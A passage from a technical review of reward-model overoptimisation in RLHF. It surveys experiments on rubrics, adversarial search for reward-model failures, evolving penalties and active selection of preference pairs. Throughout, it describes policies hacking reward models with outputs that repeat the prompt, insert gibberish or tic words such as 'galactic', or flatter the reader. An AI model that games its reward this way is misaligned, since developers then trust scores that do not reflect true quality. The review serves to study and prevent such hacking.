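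GPT-4.1 also compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model with more training. A second measure was HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria from experts.

| Labelled pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| 5,000 from the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| 5,000 from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
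| Both sets | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Labels on the better answers alone produced a worse policy than labels on the policy's own answers. Adding the better-answer labels to the policy's own pairs doubled the number of labels but raised only the win rate, not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned superficial features from the extra labels that the judge favored.

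Another possible explanation is that no pair compared a Gemini answer with one of the policy's own. The reward model learned which of two strong answers was better, but never learned directly that either was better than the policy's usual output. Pairing Gemini answers with the policy's would supply this information, though the reward model might then learn only to recognise Gemini's style.

The result also depends on scale. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have trained successful reward models on answers from other models, using up to 20 million examples. In the earlier experiment by Razin and colleagues, labeling a mix of outputs from the policy and other models also made the reward model more accurate overall. Strong answers can therefore be useful, but 5,000 labels on pairs of them were a poor substitute for labels on the policy's own outputs.

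### Turning strong answers into rubrics

Zhang and colleagues had a different use for strong answers. Instead of training a reward model on them, they used them to write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A language model checks an output against each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, with criteria weighted from 1 to 3. It then read two candidate answers and revised the rubric to distinguish between them. When there were more than two candidates, the procedure scored them all with the current rubric, gave GPT-4.1 the top two to use in revising it, and repeated these steps with the revised rubric.

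In one medical example, the prompt described a girl with symptoms of a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes. Both candidate answers made the right diagnosis and scored 18 out of 20. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added several criteria, including one that required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

To test the effect of candidate quality, the researchers used "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a "great and diverse" set from 16 leading models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric, using a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check the criteria. GPT-4.1 again judged the results against Qwen3-8B. The table gives win rates on two sets of general prompts and on health and finance prompts.

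| Training method | General, filtered prompts | General, LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitation of great answers | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Rubric from prompt only | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Rubric refined on 1 good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Rubric refined on 1 great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
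| Rubric refined on 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Rubric refined on 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The refined rubrics rank in the same order in every column. The fairest comparison of quality levels is between one good pair and one great pair, and the great pair was ahead by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Using four great pairs instead of one brought further gains, but it also added three rounds of revision. Without a test of four good pairs, those gains can't be attributed to quality. Diversity added 3.0 points in health and at most 1.0 elsewhere. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.5 points.

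Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreement between two judges wouldn't obscure the effect of the candidate answers. But a higher win rate could then partly reflect closer agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences. The professional benchmarks provide a check on this. The HealthBench score was 0.300 with the prompt-only rubric and 0.351 with the rubric refined on four great and diverse pairs. On a finance benchmark, the score rose from 0.269 to 0.302.

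### Accuracy in the high region

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better. They used pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B for the high-reward region and pairs from the untrained policy for the low-reward region.

| Rubric | High region | Low region |
|---|---|---|
| From prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
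| Refined on 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Four great pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 points in the high region and 2.7 points in the low region. This fits the researchers' argument that strong candidates improve a reward where accuracy matters most for optimisation.

The researchers counted every tie as an error, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a rubric did worse than guessing. Counting ties this way also means that some or all of the improvement could come from breaking ties. For example, a rubric that ties on 33% of pairs and is right on 60% of the rest has an accuracy of 40%. If extra criteria reduce the ties to 18%, its accuracy rises to 49%, even though it is still right on only 60% of the pairs it doesn't tie. Breaking ties is useful for training, but it is a different improvement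 from correcting wrong orderings.

The high region in this test consists of ordinary answers from a better model. It doesn't include the highest-scoring outputs under each rubric or outputs chosen because they exploit a rubric. The measurements therefore show that the rubrics got better at comparing good answers, but not whether they got better at catching hacks. The diverse rubrics produced better policies than the rubrics from four great pairs alone, even though they were slightly less accurate in the high region.

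Longer training runs on the health and finance prompts give evidence about overoptimisation. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, quality peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics refined repeatedly on diverse answers, the win rate and benchmark scores stayed high for much longer but still declined late in training.

Good answers also seem to have some value for writing criteria. In the health domain, pairs of great answers more often led GPT-4.1 to divide a complex criterion into parts or demand stronger evidence. Pairs of good answers led to 67% of the corrections to rubric errors and 57% of the added penalties or prohibitions. A rubric built only from great answers may therefore lack some penalties that could lower the scores of overrated bad outputs.

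### Searching for failures on purpose

Rather than wait for a policy to discover a hack, a developer can train a separate model to look for one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used two reward models for this. The search model earned the reward

r₁ − λ · r₂

where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, r₂ is the score from the other, and λ was between 8 and 12. It earned this only if r₁ exceeded the average score of the initial policy's outputs, and a much lower reward otherwise. The best outputs for the search model were therefore ones that the target scored above average and the other reward model scored extremely low.

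In a test with a gold judge, the team counted an attack as successful if its proxy score was above average and its gold score was far below average. The search model succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and all test prompts. Ordinary overoptimisation against the same reward model succeeded on under 3% of prompts, because its outputs were often good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

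The team also attacked three leading public reward models. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had given the worse output the higher score in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues turned these outputs into training data by pairing each with an ordinary output that answered the same prompt and scored above average, and labeling the ordinary one as preferred. Nobody checked the labels, so the method relies on extreme disagreement between the reward models as a sign of poor quality. This disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score for the search model's outputs, but only −0.05 for ordinary outputs.

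They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. In a test with real preference data, policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps. In the test with a gold judge, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability.

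Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, which the team attributed to the attacks lacking variety. This supports the idea that a few labels on each kind of obvious failure are enough. The whole process used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, so it saves labelling but requires more computing.

The search can't find errors that both reward models share. Some of it may also go towards outputs that an ordinary policy would never write, since optimisation rarely produced such blatant failures by itself. The examples still helped training stay stable for longer, but they don't replace labels on subtler flaws in the policy's own outputs.

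### Penalties for newly discovered flaws

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct the reward during training without changing the reward model. Every five training steps, their method, Dynalize, proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their proxy scores, and learns which ones training is making more probable.
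2. It looks for undesirable patterns that several of the favoured outputs share, and writes at most one new penalty.
3. A judge model checks every new output against all the active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the proxy score.
4. Penalties that no longer match any sampled output expire.

The researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and short stories, with a 35-billion-parameter policy. The proxy score kept rising in ordinary training, but scores on external benchmarks rose and then fell.

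| Training reward | Counselling benchmark, peak | Counselling benchmark, end | Writing benchmark, peak | Writing benchmark, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark. With a different judge, Kimi K3, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, so the advantage doesn't depend on using the same model for both jobs.

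Many of the flaws were harmless in a single output. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. A judge comparing two replies to one patient has no reason to object to "Okay". Ordinary preference labels can therefore miss this kind of hack even when they are on the right outputs, because the problem is visible only across many prompts.

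Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. For the counselling task, they built about 15,000 pairs from the training outputs. The preferred output in each pair triggered no penalties and had a proxy score in the top quarter, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original labels and trained a new reward model. Its average test accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original model.

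The policy then hacked the new reward model too. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the flaws were different from those found the first time. Even a large set of examples of known hacks left other errors for the policy to find. This was one round of repair, and the labels were generated from the penalties instead of by psychologists, so it doesn't rule out the kind of progress Wolf and colleagues saw over several rounds.

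Evolving penalties avoid retraining the reward model, but they require a judge to check every output. They also can't prevent a hack before it appears in the policy's outputs. The experiments covered only one task at a time.

### Feeding the policy's internal states to the reward model

A reward model normally receives only the text of an output. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also give it the policy's hidden states, the numerical representations the policy computes as it processes the text. These change during training, so they carry information about how the policy has shifted. The researchers found that hidden states tended to be more similar for two outputs with the same preference label than for two with different labels.

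R2M adds a small component that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the output. After each policy update, R2M adjusts this component and the final scoring layer, while the rest of the reward model stays fixed. This takes far less compute than retraining the whole model.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B, trained with GRPO in every case.

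| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 29.5% |
| Trained further on existing preference labels | 31.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated during training | 32.0% |
| Hidden states added, but no updates | 25.6% |
| R2M | 35.6% |

In a related test with another training algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%. The policy's hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information, if the reward model learns to use it. R2M also raised accuracy on held-out preference labels from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another.

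Huang and colleagues interpret these gains as resistance to overoptimisation, but they report final performance, not how true quality changed during a long run. R2M also collects no new external labels. For each prompt, it treats the output with the highest proxy score as preferred to the one with the lowest. Another term in the loss widens the differences between scores. If the original differences reflect a shared bias, this could amplify the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues describe.

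This limitation is serious for hacks that already rank first. In Gans's three-output example, the hack has the highest proxy score and the mediocre answer the lowest. If all three outputs appeared in a group, R2M would mark the hack as better than the mediocre answer, although its true quality is lower. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. The hidden states might help the reward model recognise the hack, but training on this pair would push the hack's score up.

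## Choosing which outputs to label with a fixed budget

A developer who has collected outputs from across the quality range still has to decide how many labels each part should get. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, gives a price of $0.25 per comparison, so 1,000 crowdworker labels would cost $250. Labels from doctors or lawyers cost far more.

### Dividing 1,000 labels

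One plan is to follow the outputs that optimisation will select. Suppose the developer sorts the outputs to each prompt by proxy score into the bottom 50%, the middle 40% and the top 10%. Since the best-of-N winner falls below quantile u with probability u^N, it comes from each slice this often:

| Samples N | Bottom 50% | Middle 40% | Top 10% | Labels needed if split 50/40/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
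| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.0× |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 19% | 1.3× |
| 4 | 6% | 59% | 34% | 2.1× |
| 16 | ~0% | 19% | 81% | 6.7× |

If labels are equally noisy in every slice, these percentages are also the best split of labels for estimating the winner's average true quality. The last column shows how many times as many labels the developer would need to reach the same precision with the 50/40/10 split that random sampling gives. Both calculations assume that the developer picks outputs within each slice with the same probabilities as best-of-N.

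When the noise differs between slices, the best division is Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

labels in a slice ∝ w · σ

Here w is the slice's weight in the table and σ is the standard deviation of its labels, which reflects both real differences in quality and judges' mistakes. A slice with n labels adds w²σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, and one more label reduces this by about w²σ²/n². The best division makes n proportional to wσ, because an extra label then reduces the variance by about the same amount in every slice.

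Suppose N = 2 and labels in the top slice are twice as noisy as the others. The products are then 0.25, 0.56 and 0.38, so 1,000 labels divide into about 210, 471 and 319. The top slice's share rises from 19% to 32%, but the variance is only 10% lower than with the original division.

When labels cost different amounts in different slices, the best number of labels for a slice is proportional to wσ/√c, where c is the cost of one label. If top labels are twice as noisy and also cost four times as much, the two effects cancel out and the shares of labels return to 25%, 56% and 19%. The top slice would then get 19% of the labels but use 48% of the money.

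The developer needs a small pilot sample to estimate the noise. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives an optimal labelling rule for comparing language models on a budget, and that rule also requires an estimate of the preference probabilities first.

Neyman allocation is optimal for estimating how good the selected outputs are. It is only a guide for training a reward model, because a training label also changes the scores of similar outputs at other quality levels. At N = 16, the formula gives almost no labels to the bottom half of outputs by quality. A reward model trained that way might never learn to recognize bad outputs, and could score some of them highly enough to be selected.

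Neyman allocation assigns more labels where they are noisier. This makes sense for estimating an average, but noise has a different effect in training. *AlpacaFarm* flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels and found that label noise caused most of the overoptimisation under best-of-N. The smallest share of flipped labels that produced it was 25%. Extra labels on hard comparisons between high-quality outputs could therefore do some harm as well as good.

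### Rules for choosing a pair

A preference label compares two outputs, so the developer chooses pairs to label. Active learning methods choose pairs in rounds, using the labels collected so far to decide which to label next. Most of these methods need a range of plausible scores for each output. A common way to get this range is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ.

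Suppose that a prompt has four outputs with these scores:

| Output | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| D | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several selection rules, including these:

- *Random pair.* Choose any two outputs.
- *Most uncertain pair.* For each pair, use the bounds to calculate the lowest and highest probability that one output beats the other, then choose the pair with the widest range. B's chance of beating C could be anywhere from 29% to 96%, so the rule picks B and C.
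- *Two likely best.* Draw a random score for each output between its bounds and take the highest scorer. Repeat until a different output wins, and pair the two. This method, double Thompson sampling, picks A and B 57% of the time and never picks D.
- *Best against worst.* Rate every output and pair the best with the worst. To avoid rating them all, double *reversed* Thompson sampling takes the highest scorer from one random draw and the lowest from another. It picks A and D 71% of the time.
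- *Largest optimistic gap.* Choose the pair with the largest difference between one output's upper bound and the other's lower bound. This rule, DeltaUCB, picks C and D, because C might be the best output of all.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies two common designs that lead to very different training data. One pairs the best of N outputs with a random one, and the other pairs it with the worst. With N = 16 and a correct ranking, only 19% of the outputs in best-against-worst pairs come from the middle 80% of the range, compared with 51% in best-against-random pairs.

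Uncertainty about which output is better can come from a close comparison or from disagreement between plausible reward models. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) chose queries by information gain, the amount a label is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. If two equally plausible models both give output A a 50% chance of beating B, the label won't help the developer tell which model is right. If one gives A a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. They tested this method on robot-style control tasks, not on language models.

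A developer can also train a model to write pairs that a reward model is uncertain about. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained two policies as opponents. The first is trained to write a reply that keeps an ensemble of preference models in agreement, and the second to write an alternative that makes them disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with a simulated judge, this produced more pairs on which the models disagreed strongly and got the preference wrong. Like the search by Bukharin and colleagues, this method can't find mistakes that all the models share.

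### Comparisons near a cut-off

In Chen and Suh's 2015 work on ranking theory, cited by Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed to find the top k items in a list depends on the quality gap at the cut-off between the top k and the rest.

Suppose the aim is to identify the best three of ten outputs, A to J, whose quality falls in equal steps. An output's distance from the cut-off is the gap in quality between it and the nearest output on the other side. The number of comparisons needed to place it correctly is roughly proportional to 1/distance². C and D, on either side of the cut-off, should then get about 70% of the comparisons, and B and E another 17%. A gets only 4%, even though it is the best output, because it is clearly in the top three.

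For best-of-N, a natural cut-off is the top 1/N of outputs. But a label near the cut-off is worthwhile only if it prevents a mistake that matters. Swapping C and D lowers quality by one step, while putting J in the top three lowers it by at least seven. The theory also assumes a fixed list in which every output gets its own comparisons. A reward model has to score unlabelled outputs too, and when it extrapolates, it can score a hack far above the cut-off.

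If the only aim is to find the best output, it helps to choose each comparison based on earlier results. The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses a design that compares every pair in a fixed set, which can rank 774 outputs with 300,000 comparisons. If labels were perfect, the same number of comparisons could find the best of 300,001 outputs through a knockout contest in which each winner faces a new output. If quality is normally distributed, the winner would on average be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the fixed design. However, the knockout contest would do little to rank the other outputs, which a reward model also has to do.

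### Large gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback*

Melikidze and colleagues tested the selection rules on about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 open language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote an answer. Each rule chose two answers, and a large AI judge rated both from 1 to 5 to decide which was better. After every 64 prompts, the team updated the ensemble that supplied the score estimates.

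They then used each set of pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, and the reward model's is its result on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the untrained models.

| Selection rule | Average rating, preferred / rejected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.5 / 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
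| Most uncertain pair | 3.7 / 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely best | 4.9 / 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best against worst, all 30 rated | 4.9 / 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 4.8 / 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest optimistic gap | 4.7 / 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Fixed large model against fixed small one | 4.5 / 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the two likely best answers produced the highest-quality data overall but led to worse policies and reward models than random selection did. The large-gap rules beat this top-two method on all four collections of prompts tested.

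The claim that the method needs only a sixth as many labels comes from the DPO results, where policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

The advantage over random pairs is also less certain for reward models. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the two large-gap rules gained an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for a single run with random pairs. The policy gains fell slightly, to 11.4 and 10.1 points, but were still more than double the gain from random pairs.

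Two features of the design may have favoured the active rules. The team tuned the rules' settings on the evaluation benchmarks, choosing from 12 combinations, while random selection had no settings to tune. The score estimates also came from an ensemble built on Skywork V2, an existing reward model that had learned from many preference labels, so a developer starting without such a model might save less.

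The policies' gains also depended on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, policies gained 16.6 points from random pairs, and 18.1 and 17.5 points from the two large-gap rules.

The last row of the table shows that a large gap isn't enough by itself. That rule, which always paired a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one, worked best for DPO but produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety. A reward model trained on these pairs could do well just by recognising the larger model's style.

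One further test comes close to varying the quality level of the labelled outputs. The team applied the likely-best-against-likely-worst rule to answers from different groups of models:

| Models that wrote the answers | Policy gain (points) |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |

Using answers from only the strongest models removed most of the benefit. But these answers were probably also closer together in quality, so the test can't separate the effect of high quality from that of a small gap. The test covered only DPO, so it doesn't show what would happen to a reward model.

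### A sceptical result

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection. It tested four small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) trained with online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs throughout training. The active rule first chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in the policy's own implied reward.

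Selecting pairs with the rule did not consistently give higher win rates than selecting them at random, whether the judge was a small reward model or one of the GPT-5 models. The rule also made each cycle of selection and training about 20 times slower.

This does not necessarily contradict *ActiveUltraFeedback*, in which Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 very different models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and chose among answers from a single policy, which may have offered few large gaps in quality.

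Their experiments include a clear case of reward hacking. When the labels for harmlessness training came from a weak reward model, DeBERTa, some policies won over 90% of comparisons scored by that same model but lost more than 10 points on general ability benchmarks.

Active selection sometimes prevented this kind of collapse. Gemma-2B's general ability fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with the active rule. The random runs had a standard deviation of 14.1 points, which suggests that a few severe collapses caused most of the loss. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. The rule may protect fragile models, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a few collapses in one small model.

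### A favourable result for close pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling pairs whose order is still in doubt. For each pair, they estimate a range for the difference between the two scores. They then choose the pair with the largest value of

width of uncertainty − |estimated score difference|

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the range. The result is how far the range extends past zero on the less likely side. In the four-output example, the difference between C and D ranges from −0.2 to 3.6, and the difference between A and B from −0.3 to 0.7. The first range is much wider, but the order of A and B is more in doubt, so the rule prefers that pair. Its first choice is B and C, whose difference ranges from −0.9 to 3.1.

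The saving can be large in theory. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a score gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. A method that keeps reducing uncertainty about every pair needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs once their order is clear, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

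They tested the rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. They trained only the final scoring layer of a reward model and left the underlying 2-billion-parameter language model unchanged. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on labels chosen by the rule consistently predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on labels chosen at random or by four other active learning methods.

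Reward models trained using the new rule also chose better answers in best-of-8 tests on 1,000 new prompts than those trained using any of the five alternatives, as judged by two larger reward models. This was true at each of three label budgets, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

In another test, on simulated data, choosing the closest pairs without considering uncertainty worked badly. Those pairs all resembled one another, so most of the labels went to one kind of comparison and gave little information about the rest.

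Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly, rather than to protect a reward model against strong optimisation. Their rule therefore gives a mistake between two poor outputs the same weight as one between two excellent outputs.

### Benchmark gains and reward hacking

None of these comparisons measures how true quality changes as optimisation increases. The DPO benchmark scores come only from the end of training, and the best-of-8 test uses a single value of N. At N = 8, only 8% of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of proxy scores, and a hack that makes up one output in 1,000 appears among the eight samples less than 1% of the time.

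RewardBench 2 scores are also weak evidence on this question. Excluding the fixed pair of Qwen models, the reward models in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table scored between about 51% and 63%. Malik and colleagues found that differences within this range had little effect on PPO results.

The large-gap rules also have a weakness that ordinary benchmarks could miss. In Gans's example, the hack and the good answer have almost the same score, so these rules would skip that comparison, as would the filter that Lin and colleagues used. The large-gap rules would instead pair the hack with an ordinary poor answer of the same true quality, and labeling that pair would do little to lower the hack's score. A rule that picked the two highest-scoring outputs would compare the hack with the good answer.

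Comparing two of the highest-scoring outputs can expose a hack, even though such pairs produced worse reward models on average. A developer could spend most of the labeling budget on large-gap pairs and reserve some labels for comparisons between the highest-scoring outputs, though this combination is untested.

The timing of labelling also matters. *D2PO* (2024) collected labels during training and used them to update a reward model, which then labelled more of the policy's outputs. On a simple word-collecting task, D2PO reached a gold reward of about 35 with 100 labels, while training the policy directly on gold labels needed 300 to reach the same reward. The study also found that a reward model's accuracy could fall almost to chance as training progressed.

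*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did measure collapse, in a related experiment on mathematics problems. The researchers trained models by treating the most common answer to each problem as correct. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the models reinforced their own mistakes. The researchers then used a limited number of true answers to correct some of the wrong labels. Correcting errors at random did not prevent the collapse, and correcting the errors that most distorted the training signal worked best.

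They measured this distortion as the distance between the updates that the wrong and right labels would produce under GRPO. If five of a model's eight answers give the same wrong result, the distance is 4.9 when one of the other three is correct and 2.8 when none is. A true label is therefore more useful when the model has found the right answer but training on the wrong label would suppress it. These results are for verifiable answers rather than preferences. The best selection also needed the true answers in advance, so the practical version has to predict which errors matter most.

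### Labelling what the optimised policy would write

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, directly address where to spend a fixed number of expert ratings before optimisation. They use the ratings to correct an AI judge, then train a policy against the corrected judge. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, they proved that the loss compared with training on the true reward is at most

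(coverage factor × remaining error) / 2β

The remaining error is the variance of the corrected judge's mistakes on the kind of outputs the experts rated. The coverage factor measures how much more common an output could become after optimisation than it was among the rated outputs. If an output makes up one in 10,000 of the rated outputs but half of what the final policy writes, the factor is at least 5,000. Even a correction that is very accurate on common outputs then guarantees little.

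To keep this factor small, the researchers propose envelope sampling. For each output, they find the highest probability it could get from optimising any reward close to the current judge's. They then choose outputs to rate in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, the developer trains a policy against the current judge, samples from it, and keeps its rarer outputs more often than its common ones.

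Envelope sampling works well in an example with one good output and many rare bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose 100 bad outputs together make up 1% of the initial policy's samples, and each rating corrects only the score of the output rated. Envelope sampling then needs about 1,500 ratings to find all 100 with 95% probability, while sampling at random from the initial policy needs about 76,000.

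In experiments on clinical notes and on a task designed to produce flattery, envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while samples from the initial policy did not. This supports labelling the frontier, including outputs that the judge overrates, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose outputs of high true quality. The guarantee also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which the researchers say a developer usually can't verify.

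### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the true quality of the labelled outputs at a fixed budget and then measured overoptimisation. The closest experiments compared outputs from different sources. Wolf and colleagues held the number of labels constant and compared outputs from earlier and later policies, while Dandapanthula and colleagues compared the initial policy's outputs with envelope samples. In both experiments, the outputs may have differed in quality, proxy score and kinds of mistakes at the same time.

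The design that Aouad and colleagues used could separate them. They had 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, all scored by a gold model. The best tenth for each prompt contains 60 outputs, enough for 30 separate pairs, or 30,000 pairs in total. A researcher could train reward models on 30,000 labels from each of these groups:

| Labelled pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Both from the bottom 50% in true quality | Effect of labelling poor outputs |
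| Both from the middle 40% | Effect of labelling middling outputs |
| Both from the top 10% | Effect of labelling excellent outputs |
| One from the top 10%, one from the middle 40% | Effect of a larger quality gap |
| One with a top-10% proxy score, one random | Effect of following the current reward model |
| Random pairs | Baseline |

The first three groups would need the same distribution of quality gaps, or the excellent pairs would be harder to judge only because they were closer in quality. The fifth group needs an initial reward model to supply the proxy scores, and that model's training labels would have to count towards the budget. The researcher should also repeat each condition with several random seeds, because in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, large gaps appeared to help reward models until the team did this.

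To measure hacking, the researcher would optimise against every reward model and record peak true quality and any later decline. For best-of-N, Aouad and colleagues already generated 8,192 outputs for each of 128 test prompts. The gold model would have to score these roughly one million outputs only once, because every condition could use the same scores. Reinforcement learning would need separate runs for each reward model, because each policy would write different outputs.

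The experiment should also include a known hack at different frequencies, such as one in 100 and one in 10,000 outputs. If errors on overrated outputs cause most of the decline, labelling outputs with high proxy scores should delay it more than labelling truly excellent outputs. If both sets of labels delayed it equally, the reward model would have learned to recognise the hack from good examples alone.
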